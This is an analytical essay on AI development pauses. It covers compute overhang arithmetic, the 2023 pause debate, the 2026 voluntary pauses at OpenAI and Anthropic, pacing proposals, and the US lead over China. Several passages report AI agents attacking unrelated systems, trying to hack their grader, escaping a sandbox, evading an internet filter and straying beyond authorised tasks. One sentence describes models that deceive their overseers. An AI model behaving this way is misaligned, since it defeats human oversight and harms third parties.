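Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months. Language models may differ, but at that rate algorithms become 1.6 times as efficient in six months. Multiplying that by the growth in computing power gives a factor of about 3.5. The table shows what happens if a pause stops more than training.

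| What stops for six months | First run afterwards, with better algorithms counted | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 3.5 times the last | None |
| Training runs and algorithmic progress | 2.2 times | About 2 months |
| Training runs and chip purchases | 1.6 times | About 4 months |
| All three | The same size | 6 months |

A pause that stops more kinds of work causes a longer lasting delay and a smaller leap. The institute's proposal covered only large training runs, so it would have produced the largest leap and no lasting delay. But algorithms would probably have improved more slowly without large models to test them on, so the true result lies between the first two rows. Developers would still have had six months to work on safety before the next large model.

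A pause could also backfire slightly by pushing development ahead of the old trend, if we further assume that developers would use their idle chips for small experiments that speed up algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved 50 percent faster during the pause, development would end up about one month ahead of the trend.

The effect of a pause also depends on how it defines a large run. The institute suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some amount of computation. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on a public ranking in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, fewer than GPT-4. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If it is right, a limit set at GPT-4's level of computation would have allowed a better model to be trained.

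Longer pauses would have a different effect, because investors would stop paying for chips that nobody was allowed to use. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. After a two-year pause, a company with an unchanged budget could then afford a training run 1.7 times as large as before, whereas runs would have grown 25-fold on the old trend. After ten years, by her estimate, it could afford a run 16 times as large. That increase would be bigger than developers usually make between one model and the next, but it would still leave them many years behind the old trend.

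These points don't answer Belrose's argument if the leap itself is the danger. Suppose a hazardous ability appears in training runs 1.8 times as large as the last. Without a pause, a developer might do a run 1.5 times as large after three months, notice the first signs and prepare. After a pause, it would go straight to a run 2.2 times as large. Tests during training help with this problem. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so even a 3.5-fold leap falls just within the interval a cautious developer had chosen for itself.

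A government could also lift the ban in stages. If it let training runs grow by half every two months, instead of every three as before the ban, developers would train all the intermediate models and be back on the old trend a year later. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage to lift a ban in such an orderly way.

### Replies from the same debate

Alexander's main reply was that the timing and length of a pause can be chosen better. In what he calls a surgical pause, the leaders stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the best models to study. They stop for slightly less time than their lead over the next country, so if China is two years behind, the pause lasts just under two years. This would answer most of the objections about safety research and rivals. But it requires knowing when danger is close and how long the lead is, and he admits that nobody may know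 either.

Alexander had asked a few safety specialists, who told him that they were still fully occupied with GPT-4. Other participants disputed Belrose's claim that safety research was going well. A model that behaves politely in tests may have learned to please the people who control it while having different goals, in which case its good behaviour proves little. The debate did not settle this.

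David Manheim defended a pause lasting until governments set up an agency to examine new frontier models. He pointed to treaties that had worked reasonably well, such as those on arms and ozone-depleting chemicals. Alexander was sympathetic because he thought regulators usually err by blocking too much. But his example of American nuclear power is oversimplified, because the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island came in 1979, four years after the regulator he credits with preventing accidents began work.

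Alexander thought the fear of a world dictatorship was silly because governments would sooner abandon a treaty than police everyone's laptop. He took more seriously Barnett's other worry, that a pause might never end, since California had more or less stopped building houses without a police state. Barnett answered that a housing ban can have exceptions, while a ban on AI fails if a single country allows it. But that makes an endless pause harder to maintain, which weakens Barnett's own warning.

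Alexander noted that expecting China to refuse is no reason not to ask. Governments can negotiate and agree to sign only if enough others do. Zach Stein-Perlman raised the less obvious danger that the United States might begin a long pause, then end it early because China was catching up. Developers would then use the overhang all at once.

### Does a failed campaign make later restraint harder?

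By 2026 the idea had reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley expressed some sympathy. A week later the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose such campaigns.

Leicht expects them to fail because proposals that unite the far ends of both parties rarely win over the moderates whose votes they need. He predicts that moderates who want some regulation will condemn the pause to prove they are not against technology, and that safety as a whole will look like a fringe concern. He writes that moderate Democrats were calling the idea "idiocy" and "China First" within hours of the bill's introduction.

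He fears success even more, because politicians facing an election would pass the domestic ban and put off the international treaty. Money, chips and researchers would then gather in other countries, where American voters have no influence.

Campaigners answer that a radical demand widens the range of ideas politicians will discuss and makes moderate proposals look reasonable. They add that a pause that is impossible today might become possible after a serious accident, if someone has prepared for it. Leicht replies that a radical demand helps only when moderates want a milder version of the same thing, as in climate policy, and he sees no such moderates in AI. He expects politicians who borrow from the campaigners to take up the popular complaint about jobs and leave out the concern about catastrophe.

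Later events do not fit Leicht's forecast very well. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which included compulsory audits, followed in July, so the moratorium bill had not stopped legislators from taking up serious safety legislation. The break-ins by AI agents that summer may explain the Act better than any campaign does, and they could have hidden some damage of the kind Leicht describes. His case would be stronger if he named legislators who had been ready to support audits but backed away because of the data-centre bill.

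### Which predictions can be checked

Many people in the debate thought a six-month pause would be useless because companies needed longer than that to prepare their next large models. They were right about OpenAI, at least that spring, but not about Google.

The institute's claim that six months was too short for others to catch up looks doubtful if only American companies had paused, because Chinese models were about seven months behind on average, and at times only four. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, hoped in September 2023 that Congress would pass AI legislation in 2024, but it passed no law restraining frontier developers that year.

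Belrose expected capabilities to grow gradually if nobody interfered. They have grown without an obvious leap, but roughly twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's index. This sharp acceleration happened without a pause. Her confidence that developers had AI systems well under control has held up less well, given the break-ins of 2026, though she was writing about chatbots rather than agents that act on their own.

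Barnett's range of 10% to 50% for a long ban can't be tested yet, since he set no date and no government has imposed such a ban. He noticed early that campaigners were moving towards bans without an end date. The institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, and in 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the 2025 call.

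The most important prediction, that a pause would end in a dangerous leap, is still untested. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 came closer to a test, but they were short and covered only part of each company's work.

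## The 2026 pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether China would catch up

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily paused part of their work, and the heads of both companies called for limits on the whole industry. Critics replied that rivals will overtake a company that slows down alone, and that China will overtake a country that does so.

### What the companies stopped

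The pauses followed break-ins that summer by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He admits that similar but less severe incidents happened at his own company, Anthropic.

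| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra came out in early September |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Releases, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
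| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | Work on less capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date | Models already on the market |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining | Smaller research projects and existing products |

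The companies themselves reported the lengths of their August pauses, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI acted after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI may have fixed the faults behind the Hugging Face attack during the August pause, but the pause did not stop agents from escaping.

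OpenAI then paused much more of its work and later said this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. It is unclear how long the September pause lasted. By early December OpenAI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 and a further unreleased model, so it had either resumed training or done some of that work before the pause.

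Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge body of text, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve security and alignment, which is how reliably a model does what its developers intend. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

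Outsiders cannot check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. But the delay was probably real. On 26 October, Anthropic had already listed it among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have exposed the company to legal action.

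The pause may still have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining would take only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024. Post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results, would take 55%. Anthropic could therefore keep using most of its computers to improve the models it already had. But its next base model would start late, and so would every later stage of work on that model.

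### Proposals to slow the whole industry

In July 2026, before any of these pauses, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter about *pacing*, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), they wanted the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026).

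Amodei went further on 12 September. He argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators much the same access as employees, as some banks do with their supervisors. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
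2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, because competition law may forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believes an extra year or two would be very useful with today's models. Scott Alexander made a similar point in 2023, when he argued for stopping just before AI becomes dangerous.

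Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis all expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully delivered. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. The limits matter because the evaluators are supposed to check whether a pause is real.

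On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into an outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of self-improvement. To control the overall pace, Congress could cap the computing power that companies use to develop new capabilities, or forbid models above a given capability level unless they have matching safeguards. UA.News reports that Amodei prefers the second option.

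Under the speed limit, a developer could not use a significantly more powerful model to improve later models for 60 to 90 days after training it, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would barely slow a company that needs a year for each generation. But if AI systems became able to build their own successors in two weeks, a company could go through 26 generations in a year without the rule and only three to five with it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work.

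Hours after the second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. The limits would rise in stages, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a passage the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

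perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that developers calculate perplexity in different ways. For example, two models that both give a passage a total probability of 2<sup>−300</sup> predict it equally well, but if one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their perplexities are 8 and 4.

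Perplexity also measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's own figures as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly everything OpenAI gained from reasoning models in that time. OpenAI also wants to use other tests, but UA.News notes that its statement doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

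### Refusals and the charge of self-interest

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said in Ireland. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. A moratorium was a stronger measure than Amodei had proposed, and he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

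Other critics suspected *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to keep out competitors. David Sacks made this accusation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race and should not set its pace. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) had listed other unflattering explanations for the lull, such as saving money before a stock market listing or running out of computing power.

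In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, giving its critics more to criticize. One of its lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public and most people are wary of the AI industry.

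The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, so they burden small companies more. The waiting period could burden the leader more, because Anthropic's own version applies only to models that advance the frontier. Under a similar law, a follower could keep working while the leader waited. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose that.

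Chinese commentators mostly saw the proposals as an attempt to hold China back. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing and says the leading companies want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running". OpenAI did slow down within about ten days. But the commentators are right that Amodei wants to widen the American lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs tighter limits on chips for China and measures to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models.

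### Did American rivals move ahead?

A company that pauses alone may fall behind. Fudan University describes a proposal for a joint pause whose designers argued that a single laboratory would lose ground technically and commercially by pausing, without making AI much safer. The 2026 pauses are a chance to see whether this happens.

Google did not slow down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents by the testing company Artificial Analysis. These releases are not evidence that Google sped up in response to OpenAI's second pause. Google had announced a Gemini 4 model on 30 September, ten days after the incident that led to that pause, so it must have done most of the work on that model before OpenAI stopped.

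It is less clear whether xAI and Meta, the other two large American developers, gained. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, six days before OpenAI announced its first pause. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, the same week. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down, but also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

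The companies that paused also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's general index at the end of September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Most models take months to get from pretraining to release, so delaying the start of pretraining from November to January can only affect rankings in 2027. A fair test would be whether Anthropic releases its next base model later than its rivals release theirs, and by how much.

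According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had earlier held back the release of Mythos, from February to June 2026, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet by September Karpf thought Anthropic was winning. This suggests that a leader can stay ahead despite a four-month delay, though Anthropic could still use Mythos internally during the delay.

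There is little public evidence on whether either company lost customers. OpenAI has not put a figure on its "real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the six-week delay. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Google may have gained some ground in coding, but nothing links that gain to the pauses.

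### What China gains by following

If all American developers slowed down, the main concern would be whether Chinese developers also slowed down or kept their pace and took the lead. According to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, the United States could slow down considerably and still stay ahead, because Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress.

ChinaTalk calls this dependence *drafting*, after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. Distillation is one form of it. A follower can also use methods the leader has already shown to work, or buy the same training data months later for much less. If one of two otherwise identical laboratories waits and pays a tenth as much for its data, it gets the same results from that data and can spend the savings on something else.

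The analysis starts from estimates made in the debate about chip controls. By those estimates, Chinese developers lag American ones by an average of seven months. America's 16-fold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The Institute for Progress based the 6.5-month figure on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together are worth somewhat more.

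At 13 months for four doublings, American developers would lose about 3.25 months of their lead before drafting each time they halved their computing power. In symbols,

*L* = 3.25 × log<sub>2</sub>(*R*) − *D*,

where *L* is the lead in months, *R* the ratio of American to Chinese computing power and *D* the value of drafting in months. The effect of a cut depends on whether drafting is worth a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the gap.

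| American computing power | Ratio to China's | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting is worth 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut to a half | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |
| Cut to an eighth | 2 | 3.25 months | None | 1.6 months |

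Halving American computing power would shrink the present lead by between a quarter and a half. The last column is probably more accurate for large cuts, since a follower has less to copy as it catches up. ChinaTalk expects a limit of this kind to reduce the lead but not eliminate it. That seems right for a halving but less certain for a cut to a quarter of current computing power.

The figure of 3.25 months assumes that every doubling is worth the same, and that computing power grows and algorithms improve as fast in one country as in the other. It agrees well with the growth rates used earlier for the overhang argument. If training runs grow fivefold a year and better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, effective computing power grows about 12.6-fold a year. It then doubles every 3.3 months, so a developer with half as much would be 3.3 months behind.

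A law that capped American computing power at a fixed level would be much riskier than one that cut it by a given share. If American developers added no more computing power while China's tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025, America's 16-fold advantage would disappear in about two and a half years. China would struggle to grow that fast with its own chips. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic policy paper cites a forecast that Huawei's total computing capacity will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

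Chinese developers might also make up for scarce chips with better methods, as Brookings, a Washington think tank, says they have had to do. This argument is open to the same doubts here as in the debate over chip controls. If scarcity does make engineers more inventive, a limit on American computing power should make engineers in the United States somewhat more inventive too.

### Slower training or later release

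Congress could instead make American developers wait longer before releasing finished models. ChinaTalk argues that this would preserve the American lead better than limiting computing power, because Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. If learning from American models saves them about six months, holding those models back for an extra six months may remove most of that benefit.

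The result depends on which models one compares. Suppose American companies already hold their best models for two months before release, as ChinaTalk assumes, and Chinese models trail the released ones by seven months. Chinese models are then nine months behind the best internal American models. If American companies held their models for eight months instead, and Chinese developers could no longer draft at all, that gap would grow by four months, to about 13. But the best American model on sale would be only five months ahead of its Chinese competitor, instead of seven, so customers and politicians might think China was catching up.

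Releasing models later also does not slow the growth of capability inside the companies. ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing for this reason, though it notes that a government could combine later release with limits on computing power. The model whose escape led to OpenAI's August pause was unreleased, so a rule about release dates would not have prevented the escape. Amodei's waiting period addresses this problem better, because it limits what a company may do with a new model internally.

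Developers may already be making drafting harder. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who collect it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If these defences last, the American lead should grow even if releases aren't delayed, and delaying them would add less to it. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

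Coding ability is especially hard to protect, because a user can learn from the changes a model makes to a program without seeing the model's reasoning. Anthropic attributes about 13 million of the 16 million Chinese exchanges it disclosed in February to the developer MiniMax, which concentrated on coding by agents. In September Anthropic described a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. The American lead may therefore be smallest in coding, which is also the skill that matters most for hacking and for recursive self-improvement.

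These calculations leave out theft. Anyone who stole the weights of an unreleased model would erase most of the American lead at once, which is a good reason to spend time on security. If the true lead is nine months, a six-week delay uses about 15% of it. Considering only the lead over China, Anthropic's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a theft by more than about 15 percentage points.

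Agreements with Beijing would make all of this less important, but they would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missiles, but according to the New Indian Express, a data centre training a successor to an AI model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The newspaper also describes a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a follower. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when its chip supply is cut. If the model is right, giving Beijing evidence about incidents could help an agreement more than further limits on chips.

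### How far ahead is far enough?

Amodei wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should therefore keep this lead "as large as possible". On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that stricter chip controls would make them more comfortable with pacing. When she asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the size of the lead is not the real obstacle. Without a stated target, people can use "get ahead first" to argue against slowing down however large the lead becomes.

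Qian thinks people still fear that China will catch up, even when Chinese models trail on every general measure, because of China's researchers, electricity and data. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use the extra power for computation without advanced chips. Developers in both countries pretrain mostly on the same, largely Western, internet.

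Johnson's refusal fits her argument, since he warned of losing the country's edge when American models were months ahead. But a sensible government might want a larger lead as a margin for error, because estimates of the lead range from under two months to more than seven, depending on the test. Anthropic's own policy has the same problem, since it doesn't define a "significant lead".

Opponents of pacing could answer Qian by specifying how large a US lead they would need to accept a slowdown, and which index should measure it. If the United States reached that lead and they still opposed a slowdown, she would be right about them. Until someone specifies the lead required, tighter chip controls may widen the US lead without making a slowdown any more acceptable.
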